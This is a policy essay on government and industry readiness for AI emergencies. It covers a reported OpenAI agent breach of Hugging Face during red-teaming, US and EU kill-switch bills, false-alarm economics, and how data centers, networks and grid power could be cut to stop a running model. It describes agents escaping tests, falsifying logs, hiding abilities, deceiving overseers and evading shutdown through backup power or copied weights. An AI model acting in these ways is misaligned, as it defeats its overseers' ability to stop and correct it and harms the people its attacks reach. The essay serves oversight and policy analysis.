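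Albanese's government reacted quickly once the breach was public. By November 10 it had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, though it did not publish the review's findings. It plans a dedicated AI regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and expects to introduce legislation in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, writes that AI companies will have to report hacks. The review's recommendation on reporting is weaker, asking the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Many American bridge owners and Texas power companies ignored for years the recommendations they were given.

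### Why nobody volunteers to pay

Emergency planning benefits everyone, but as Mengesha argues, the burden falls on the few who do it. Developers have another reason to hold back. A written promise to stop at a certain point limits what they can do when a rival is catching up, and vague promises are useful in negotiations with regulators.

Readiness also declines over time. Warning indicators need data and analysts every year, and Mengesha expects that without steady funding they will be reduced to occasional check-ins that no longer give any warning. The medical stockpile's supply of masks ran down in a similar way.

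Even with better prevention, governments need to be able to respond to failures. If safeguards stop 99% of the attempts and accidents that could cause a dangerous failure, and there are 100 of these a year, the chance that at least one gets through in a year is about 63%.

The climate-game experiments that Mengesha cites, from a 2014 paper by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, help explain why uncertainty about thresholds makes this worse. In an invented example of one way this can happen, ten countries each lose $50 million in a disaster if their combined spending on prevention falls below some threshold.

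Suppose ten countries know the threshold is $100 million, and each plans to pay $10 million. A country that drops out saves $10 million but causes the disaster and loses $50 million, so it pays. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between $50 million and $150 million. If all ten pay $10 million, the chance of disaster is 50%. If one drops out, the chance rises to 60%. That adds $5 million to the country's expected loss, but it saves $10 million by not paying, so it drops out. The others do the same for the same reason, until nobody pays and the disaster is certain. They would all have been safe if each had paid $15 million.

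Every country in the example understands the danger and calculates correctly. Each country's payment is decisive when the threshold is known, but adds only a little to everyone's safety when the threshold is uncertain. AI thresholds are similarly uncertain, and the ones developers have published differ.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to improve coordination. A public authority would keep a library of possible AI emergencies chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure companies and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps, such as two organizations each expecting the other to disconnect a server. Some filings would stay confidential. A basic version would need only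 a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

Mengesha thinks openness about plans could achieve a lot even without legal commitments. That is plausible where everyone wants the same outcome and the obstacle is confusion, as with OpenAI's email to the wrong inbox, but less so in the ten-country game, where publishing honest plans would only confirm that everyone intended to drop out. The proposal also includes bonds that participants would forfeit if they broke their promises, which could change the result. In the game, a country gains a net $5 million by dropping out, so a bond of more than $5 million would make staying in the better choice. Companies are unlikely to post such bonds voluntarily, though Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing resources or government contracts.

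Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could fail in other ways. Companies might file impressive plans that they can't carry out, officials might mistake a full registry for readiness, and the industry might influence the choice of scenarios.

### Planning for the wrong emergency

Another objection is that a government will probably prepare for the wrong emergency. Pandemic flu topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this omission made the response to COVID-19 ineffective. In the 2000s, American planners based a national list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and the list still reflected those scenarios long after the main threats had changed.

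The alternative is general resilience, which means limiting the damage from many kinds of disaster with measures such as backup power and hospitals that can work without a network. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*. A government that invests in resilience doesn't need to guess which failure will come, or even whether AI will cause it.

The choice depends partly on how much of the total danger comes from AI. Suppose the same budget could buy an AI plan that reduces losses from AI emergencies by 40%, or general measures that reduce losses from all emergencies by 10%. The AI plan is better if AI accounts for more than a quarter of the total expected loss. If the plan fits only half of AI emergencies, as might happen with one like the flu plans, AI would have to account for more than half. People who consider AI an ordinary technology will put its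 share well below half, and people who expect loss of control will put it far above. The World Internet Conference's comparison can't settle the question because it generally doesn't count cybersecurity or data-protection rules that don't mention AI.

The Medicare breach supports both sides. A staffed contact line and faster escalation would help with any cyberattack. But most of the delay was at OpenAI, an American company, and better general resilience in Australia would not have made it review its test records sooner.

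Mengesha and colleagues suggest a way for governments to avoid planning around a single scenario. They collected 28 deliberately varied scenarios, covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each, they rated whether a given government capability would be useful, whether officials could improvise it in time and whether anything else could replace it. A government would then buy the capabilities that helped in many scenarios, plus cheap protection against the worst ones.

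In their pilot, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries helped in the widest range of scenarios. Containing a deployed system mattered in fewer scenarios, but was more likely to decide the outcome in those. Existing institutions could handle part of the response to biological threats and cyberattacks, but much less of the response to loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities. If each worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work at once only 28% of the time. That would be a strong argument against preparing only partly for loss of control, but there are too few ratings to support it yet. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each scenario, and calls the results illustrative.

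General and specific preparation can also reinforce each other. Gruetzemacher points out that the measures needed to contain a dangerous AI system, such as shutting down parts of a network or power grid, could do enormous harm. Backup supplies of food, medicine and electricity would reduce that harm, and officials are more likely to order a network shut down in time if they know their hospitals can manage without it for a week.

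## Who could order a dangerous model shut down

Gruetzemacher's first step in managing an AI incident is to contain the system, which requires someone who can stop it. In early December 2026, no US federal law required AI developers to be able to shut down their models or gave an official a specific power to order a shutdown. Members of Congress had introduced several bills to change this, often calling the shutdown mechanism a "kill switch".

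### What refineries already have

Refineries and chemical plants have used emergency shutdown systems for decades. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes "safety instrumented systems" that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. In a simple system, a sensor measures the pressure in a tank, a small computer compares it with a limit, and a valve cuts off the inflow if the pressure is too high. Engineers usually keep this equipment separate from the plant's ordinary controls, so that one fault is less likely to disable both.

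An international standard, IEC 61511, grades industrial safety systems by how often they would fail when needed. The lowest grade allows up to one failure in 10 emergencies, and the third allows up to one in 1,000.

Plants can't meet these grades without regular tests, because a stuck valve gives no sign of trouble until someone tries to close it. Suppose hidden faults appear at a rate of r per year, and the plant tests the system every T years and repairs whatever it finds. The chance that the system is broken at a random moment is then about r × T / 2. If r is 0.02, that chance is about 1% with yearly tests and almost 10% with tests every ten years.

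An AI equivalent would need a technical means of stopping the model, an owner who operates it, someone with the authority to order a shutdown, a rule for when to act, and drills to check that everything works. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had the means and the authority to stop the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, but they had no rule under which what they had found was reason enough to stop it.

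### Narrow and broad switches

An AI system depends on chips, data centers, networks and software, and someone could interrupt it at any of these levels. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has that control at a given level the "intervention owner", and point out that this may not be the company that developed the model.

Each level has narrow and broad options. A network operator can block one internet address or disconnect many, and a data center operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader actions are more likely to stop the incident but disrupt more people who have nothing to do with it.

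The right response depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can cut off that account or block its internet address. If an agent has escaped without the developer's knowledge, stopping it may take several broader actions by different owners. Feldgoise and colleagues write that before giving an order, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to stop it, who can carry it out and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

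In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers have left much unclear about an AI kill switch, including who would use it, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

### California's vetoed requirement

California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 was the first major attempt to require developers to be able to shut down their models. It covered models whose training used more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to state in writing when it would do this, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

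Under the bill, no official could order a shutdown directly, but the state's attorney general could ask a court to intervene. The bill also required yearly outside audits of compliance starting in 2026. An auditor might not have tested the shutdown switch, but would have had a reason to ask whether anyone had tested it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Senate Bill 53, the narrower law that California passed the next year, requires safety plans and incident reports but not a shutdown capability.

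### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

The bill covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it is worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. An expert interviewed by TechTarget expects few companies to reach that revenue.

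Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to write a rule requiring covered companies to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from running
- end all users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down

Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which includes unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also includes some behavior that does no measurable harm, such as a model interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend.

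After such an incident, DHS could order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of what happened, up to a full shutdown. It would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed the order, and DHS would then check that it had.

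The department could give this order only after deciding that an incident "has occurred". If officials learned that an AI agent was about to attack a hospital network, they could urge the developer to act but could not yet use the emergency power.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $20 million is about 15 days' revenue. For one with $50 billion, it is about 15% of one day's revenue, so a company that large could afford to keep running its model while it fought the order. DW notes that even if the bill passes, the government would rely on the cooperation of private companies. But the bill lets DHS refer a case to the attorney general, who could seek a court order, and few large companies would openly defy one.

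### Would it have covered the breach that prompted it?

The bill probably would not have applied to the breach, because its definition of an incident leaves out anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

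This exclusion makes sense because testers try to provoke dangerous behavior to study it, and a company might test less if it had to report every time they succeeded. But the exclusion should cover only behavior that stays inside the test, such as hacking a simulated company. A model that hacks a real company has harmed an outsider, even if its developer was testing it at the time.

DHS could argue that the breach was covered anyway. Under the bill, red-teaming takes place "in a controlled environment", and agents on Hugging Face's servers had left that environment. OpenAI could reply that this was still "other structured testing", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A court might take months to decide, which is a serious flaw in an emergency power.

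It is less clear whether the bill excludes unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems that a company offers to others. But the bill defines the technology by its computing cost alone, and the requirement to offer it to others is part of the definition of a company. OpenAI might therefore meet that definition because it offers ChatGPT, and then have to be able to stop its unreleased models too.

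DHS would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology each year, so it could settle that question by rule. It would have no similar duty to update the definition of an incident, so Congress would probably have to fix the testing exclusion. Excluding only behavior that stays within the test environment would be enough.

### What is law in December 2026

In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to a leadership post, wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to start again with a new bill.

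Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. Developers, not the government, would decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul of Kentucky objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected that as another delay. Paul's objection blocked the bill, but it doesn't show how a majority would have voted.

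Representative Thomas Kean has also introduced kill-switch legislation in the House. Among other senators, Bernie Sanders supports a ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley has proposed a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley proposals to advance.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on September 18 to speed up independent oversight of AI and move toward creating a kill switch. A governor can tell state agencies to work on these goals, but generally can't impose a new duty on private companies without the legislature.

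Congress might also limit what states can do. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas including outside audits and incident reporting. That could have blocked a state rule requiring outsiders to inspect a developer's shutdown switch. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let more protective state laws stand.

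The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September (Hale 2026). The title of Hale's article, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes one objection, that a British switch would not stop systems built in America. This is a fair point about models that run abroad, but Britain could still block British customers from using them or shut down copies running in British data centers.

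The European Union already has some of the powers that American lawmakers are debating. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, on companies that refuse. But this power mainly covers the European market, so a company could withdraw a model there and keep running it elsewhere. The act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, so it may have the same gap as the American bill.

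| Measure | Who would decide on a shutdown | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 1047 | The developer, under conditions it had set out in writing | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer or DHS | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate |
| California's executive order | Not settled, since the order only advances the creation of a switch | Signed in September 2026 |
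| EU AI Act | The European Commission, for the European market | In force, with fines since August 2026 |

### What developers can already do

A developer that runs a model on servers it controls can already stop it. The developer can close an account, withdraw one version of a model or turn off the service. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that returning users to the previous version took about 24 hours, partly because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. An emergency stop could be much faster if the company accepted more disruption.

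In the July breach, OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests more than five and a half hours after the security alert on July 19. The staff were able to stop the tests, so most of the avoidable delay seems to have come before anyone decided to act. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule addresses that delay.

No developer appears to have published an outside test of its emergency shutdown. A proper test would measure how long after an order the last copy stops running. It would include copies that employees use for research and copies that customers reach through another company's cloud service, which the developer may not be able to turn off by itself.

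A developer's own assurance is a poor substitute for such a test. Most of the Texas power companies that had declared themselves ready for the winter of 2021 still had equipment freeze.

The AI Kill Switch Act does little to fix this. It would require companies to "maintain a technical capability", but it doesn't mention drills. DHS would have to verify a shutdown only after ordering one. DHS would also publish shutdown standards within 180 days, but these would be voluntary. The bill doesn't require DHS to include testing in its binding rule, though DHS could perhaps do so because a switch that has never been shown to work hardly meets the capability requirement.

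### False alarms

The main worry about a tested and well-run switch is that someone will use it when nothing is wrong. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. The House bill's cost and revenue tests would exclude most specialized medical software, but a hospital might use a product built on a covered model.

False alarms would be common even if officials made good decisions. Suppose that shutting down a popular model costs its users $100 million, while a real incident would do $10 billion in damage that a shutdown would prevent. The shutdown is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real, because 1% of $10 billion is $100 million. An official who acted on alarms with a 2% chance of being real would be deciding correctly, but about 49 in 50 of those alarms would be false, and few officials would keep their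 jobs after that many false alarms.

Milder action is a partial solution. Suppose slowing the model costs users $5 million and, if the alarm is real, prevents $5 billion in damage, half the total. Slowing it is worthwhile when p, the probability that the alarm is real, is above 0.1%. A full shutdown costs another $95 million and prevents the other $5 billion in damage, so it is worthwhile only when p is above 1.9%. Between those two figures, the official should slow the model and keep investigating.

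The House bill contains a similar idea. DHS would have to consider requiring a graduated system in which a company could slow a model, disable one of its abilities, suspend it or shut it down, depending on how severe and immediate the risk is. But DHS could then decide not to require it.

Industrial plants also reduce false alarms by using several sensors, for example by requiring two of three to agree. If each sensor wrongly signals danger 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, two or more will do so together only about 0.03% of the time. If each sensor also misses 1% of real dangers, the same rule makes missed dangers rarer too. AI monitors may gain less because similar models are likely to make similar mistakes. Combining a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning with ordinary security logs would probably work better than using three copies of the same monitor.

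### Users who depend on the model

Businesses worry about losing a service they rely on, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organizations to plan for a shutdown. Losing an AI model for a day might slow an office's paperwork, but a hospital that depended on one for scheduling or prescriptions could have to delay treatment.

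The House bill would require DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version is often the easiest replacement because the developer already knows how to run it. Switching to one won't help if the dangerous behavior began several versions ago, or if an attacker has taken over the servers that run every version.

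A hospital could instead sign a backup contract with another developer, but this might not work if every customer switched at once. If a developer with 40% of the market shut down, its rivals would have to increase their output by two-thirds to serve all its customers. None of them has much reason to keep that many chips idle. Officials would therefore need to decide in advance which users come first, as utilities do when they spare hospitals from rolling blackouts.

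The dependence argument can also support a shutdown requirement. A hospital that can't go a day without a model is already at risk, because a power cut, a software fault or the developer's bankruptcy could stop the service. Planned shutdown drills would expose this dependence while there was still time to fix it. TechTarget reports that some companies are adding provisions resembling a kill switch to their contracts with AI suppliers without waiting for a law.

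### Political abuse

If officials could shut down a major AI model, a president could use that power against a company that had criticized the government or refused a military contract. The threat of a shutdown might be enough to pressure the company, even without an order. The president can fire the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the House bill requires the secretary to consult other officials but not to get their consent.

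The bill has some protections. DHS would have to report each order to Congress. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The company could challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. But asking DHS to reconsider would not suspend the order, and the order would have no expiration date. A company could therefore be shut down for weeks before a judge ruled.

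Suspending every order during an appeal would defeat the orders' purpose, because an agent can do a great deal of harm in 48 hours. A better compromise would be for orders to take effect immediately but expire after, say, seven days unless a court extended them. The government would then have to show its evidence soon, and if it had abused its power, the company would lose a week of business instead of months.

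Kennedy's approach of leaving the switch with the developer avoids this danger but creates a conflict of interest. The developer would bear much of the cost of a shutdown, while other people might suffer most of the harm from waiting. It would also decide whether its own product was out of control, using information that outsiders couldn't see.

### Copies beyond the developer's reach

A developer's switch stops only the copies the developer controls. Congressman Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) reproduces an August interview in which he justified the bill's urgency by pointing to unauthorized hacks by "advanced closed-weight models". A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights secret, but developers of open-weight models publish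 them and can't switch off the copies other people have downloaded.

The House bill might not cover open-weight developers. It applies to companies that offer a model through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and a file that people download and run themselves doesn't clearly fit that description. DHS would have to consider how companies release their weights when it updated the definitions, but changing the definitions wouldn't give a developer control over copies on other people's computers.

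A shutdown switch can still help after a system escapes if the model's weights remain on the developer's computers, though critics sometimes call it useless against any escaped system. In July, OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model's weights had left OpenAI. Stopping the model on OpenAI's computers would have prevented the agents from planning anything further, although programs they had already installed elsewhere could have kept running. If an agent had copied the weights to rented servers, the switch would not have been enough, and someone would have had to find the servers and cut off their power or cloud access.

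A developer's ability to shut down a model is most useful before the weights leave the developer's control, so a model that can hide its intentions is a particular problem. FindLaw asks how anyone would know if models became very good at concealing their abilities. The House bill counts such concealment as an incident, but the company's 15 days to report it would start only when the company discovered it.

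### Why an untested switch is cheaper

A developer can easily claim that its model has an off switch, but proving it could mean turning off a service that millions of people use. If a developer earns $50 billion a year, shutting everything down for an hour would cost it up to $5.7 million in sales. Two such drills a year would cost up to about $11 million, not counting annoyed customers or problems restarting the service.

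Suppose, as in the worked example, that each year there is a 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster that a working switch could prevent. If the drills reduced the switch's chance of failing from 30% to 5%, they would save society an average of 0.01 × 0.25 × $50 billion, or $125 million a year. But if courts made the developer pay for only a tenth of the harm, the developer would save only $12.5 million a year. It would have little reason to run the drills, even though they would benefit society by about eleven times their cost.

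These figures are invented, but they suggest that unpriced tail risk is the main reason for leaving a switch untested. Customers and lawmakers also can't tell a tested switch from an untested one, so a developer earns about the same goodwill from either. A failed drill could even hurt the developer by creating a written record that the switch didn't work.

The House bill would ease the last problem in one way and worsen it in another. It would keep secret what companies tell DHS, and it would excuse technical defects that a company fixed within 30 days of discovering them. A developer could therefore run a drill and report the results without much fear of a fine. But a developer that never ran a drill would never discover a defect, so its 30 days would not begin. On a literal reading, that developer might not owe a fine even if the switch first failed in an emergency, as long as it repaired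 the switch within the next 30 days.

This can continue because no US agency has both the duty and the power to require a test. Divided responsibility matters more when several companies must act together, because a developer can't organize a realistic drill without its cloud providers and largest customers. Budget cycles explain less, because a frontier developer doesn't depend on a yearly vote for its money.

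Not every shutdown test has to be expensive. Fully closing a refinery's main valve stops production, so some refineries close it only partway to check that it moves. A developer could similarly shut down one region's servers at a quiet hour, or a model with few users, and invite an outsider to time it. This would reveal many ordinary faults, such as expired passwords or a backup that doesn't start, but it would not prove that the whole system could stop at once.

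Testing the chain of command would be cheaper still. An official could call a developer at three in the morning with a practice order and time how long it took to reach someone with the authority to carry it out. This could reveal a weakness like the inbox that slowed Australia's response to the Medicare breach.

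## Finding and cutting off the computers a model runs on

Practicing emergency calls to a developer is useful only if the developer can stop the model. If copies are running on someone else's machines, officials will have to call cloud providers, data center operators, network companies or electric utilities. Stopping an AI system by acting on the cloud accounts, data centers, chips or power it uses is called a compute-level response. In late 2026, US law offered no quick way to cut a data center's power, and a rule to register the largest data centers was still a draft.

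### From the cloud account to the power line

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not shut them down. Responders would have to choose among several layers, most of which have different owners.

The narrowest target is a cloud account, which a customer uses to rent servers from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. The provider can suspend one account without disturbing its other customers, but somebody has to tell it which account to suspend. The next target is the servers themselves. A cloud company controls the machines in its own buildings, while a colocation data center rents out space and power to customers who bring their own. A responder at a colocation center needs to know who owns which machines before switching any off, because those in the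 next rack may belong to an unrelated customer, such as a hospital.

The data center's operator can shut down the whole building if the responder can reach someone on duty with the authority to do it. Cutting the network connection isolates the machines but leaves them running. Large sites often buy connections from several companies, so the responder needs a complete list of those providers. The electric utility can also disconnect the site from the grid, but before asking for that, the responder should know which other customers share the line and how long the site's backup power will last. Officials could write down most of this information in advance at little expense.

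### Why a running model is harder to find

Training a frontier model takes an enormous cluster of chips, but a copy can run on far fewer. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Running the model takes about 2 × N calculations for each token it processes.

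Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^25 calculations. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second, the developer needs about 7,000 chips to finish in 100 days. Running 100 agents on the finished model, each processing 50 tokens a second, takes 2 × 10^15 calculations per second. Twenty chips can do this even if they work at only a quarter of their training speed.

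These figures are invented, and some real models are larger, but the gap is typical. At roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the training cluster draws about 9 megawatts (MW), as much as a small town. The 20 chips fit in three servers and draw less than 30 kilowatts. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have produced it.

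### Could the government cut the power?

Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials in the US could currently cut an AI system's electricity quickly within the law if they had to stop it. The researchers treat a power cut as the last of six steps because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
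| 2. Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It holds accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the data center | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compel network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges, colocation operator | Many companies must act, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
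| 6. Cut the grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Planners can't simply multiply the failure probabilities of the first five steps, because the failures may not be independent. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause several of them itself, for example by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or feeding them false monitoring data. If each step had an independent 20% chance of failing, all five would fail in only about one in 3,000 emergencies, but linked failures could make this more common.

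Their main example involves a moderately dangerous system. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a colocation data center. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments. The developer can't shut the agent down because it controls neither the adapted version nor the servers. The firm doesn't notice anything wrong because the agent is falsifying its logs.

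The example is deliberately modest because the law matters most in a smaller emergency. In a threat to civilization, officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside. Cutting power also makes sense only if officials can find the agent and issue an order before it can move to other computers. Colgan and colleagues accept that some agents may be able to move too quickly for this.

They list five reasons a power cut could fail, including backup power, the difficulty of finding the machines, and legal and institutional uncertainty. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains part of the legal problem, which is that electricity rules don't anticipate an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away.

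The closest federal power is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. *The President and the Power Grid*, a Michigan Law Review article, says it lets the Energy Department order temporary connections of power plants and transmission lines during a war or emergency. That is a poor fit for a rogue model in a data center with plenty of electricity. The department has interpreted its emergency powers broadly before, declaring an electricity shortage in Michigan after state and federal regulators had found that a power plant there wasn't needed. An administration might try something similar with a data center, but it would risk a lawsuit.

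States traditionally regulate electricity sales to final customers, including data centers. When the Energy Department asserted that FERC, the federal energy regulator, could set procedures for connecting very large customers to the grid, former FERC chairman Mark Christie told Law360 that this was "a great intrusion on state authority". The federal government's power to order a data center disconnected is unlikely to be clearer than its disputed power to set connection rules.

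Some states are making it easier to disconnect data centers when the power grid is in trouble. Particle.news' *States and Grid Operators Advance Emergency Cutoffs for AI Data Centers* describes a Texas law directing regulators to write standards for cutting off large power users in these emergencies. The equipment used to do this could also be useful against a rogue model, but the law wouldn't authorize that use.

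Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route if private companies won't act voluntarily, and that the grid is at best a weak backstop. They also criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. Even the kill-switch bills that require developers to be able to stop their own models would not help much in the Brown example, where the developer controls nothing.

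In that example, the data center's operator could probably solve the problem fastest by switching off the firm's machines. But an operator that does this after a phone call risks a lawsuit from the customer. Congress could protect operators that follow an official request in good faith, much as it limited companies' liability for sharing information about Y2K.

### When data centers lost the grid and kept running

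Backup power weakens the last step because data centers are built to keep running when the grid fails. Batteries take over immediately and last long enough for generators, usually diesel, to start. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which these systems kept data centers running, probably those in July 2024 and July 2026, when data centers in northern Virginia suddenly switched to backup power.

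On July 10, 2024, a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed. Automatic equipment kept trying to restore the line, causing six voltage drops in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, data centers drawing about 1,500 MW switched to backup power. Many had controls that count disturbances and, typically after three in a minute, keep the site on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW therefore stayed off the grid for hours. *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2025) reports that 60 of the area's more than 200 data centers switched over.

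The second event was much larger. On July 22, 2026, part of another line pulled loose, and about 3,800 MW of demand moved to backup power, according to *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton's (2026) report to the regional grid operator PJM. That was almost 4% of all demand on PJM's grid. The demand returned to the grid within 30 minutes. PJM also records a transfer of about 1,500 MW in February 2025.

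These events show that backup power works on a large scale, but they were not tests of a deliberate shutdown. The data centers disconnected themselves, and in 2024 the utility's equipment did not disconnect any of them. After a deliberate cut, grid power would not return, and the site would run only until its fuel ran out.

Backup generators could keep a data center running for a long time after grid power is cut. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, citing Virginia's environmental agency, reports that a substation fire in Loudoun County left data centers on backup power for several days in the summer of 2025. With fuel deliveries, a site could run for longer. An operator willing to switch off the generators would presumably also be willing to switch off the servers, so cutting grid power adds little unless the operator refuses or can't be reached.

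Disconnecting a single 100 MW data center would probably not endanger the wider grid. In the 2026 event, PJM lost more than 33 times that much load and brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes.

Federal officials also gained experience in 2026 with moving data centers off the grid, though the purpose was to keep them running. In January the Energy Department allowed PJM to have data centers use their own generators during a cold spell, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*. It issued similar orders for the summer's heat waves, but grid operators told Spotlight PA (2026) they had not needed to use them. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that an October order also allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to backup power. These orders give officials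 a reason to learn whom to call at each site, which would also help in an AI emergency.

### Drastic options

If copies of a model spread around the world, officials might consider much more destructive measures. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone: an electromagnetic pulse from high above the Earth, a global internet shutdown, and a specialized AI built to fight the rogue one.

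All three have serious drawbacks. A high-altitude nuclear explosion can produce a pulse that damages electronics and power lines over a huge area, including those that hospitals and water systems need. One explosion would not cover the world, and a country that set off several would be attacking its neighbors. Shutting down the internet would require action across tens of thousands of separately run networks and would cut off the responders' own communications. A specialized AI would have to spread through other people's computers to do its job, so its makers could lose control of it too.

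Gruetzemacher reserves shutting down power systems for the most severe of three classes of incident, in which officials accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. For accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise them, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. These would be quick to reset, and governments could introduce them now while losing fairly little political support.

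Drastic measures become tempting mainly when nobody knows where a model is running. If officials knew where the large groups of AI chips were and who ran them, they would have more chances to act before a model spread to unknown computers.

### The missing inventory

The United States started to build an inventory of large AI clusters and then stopped. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 calculations per second. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

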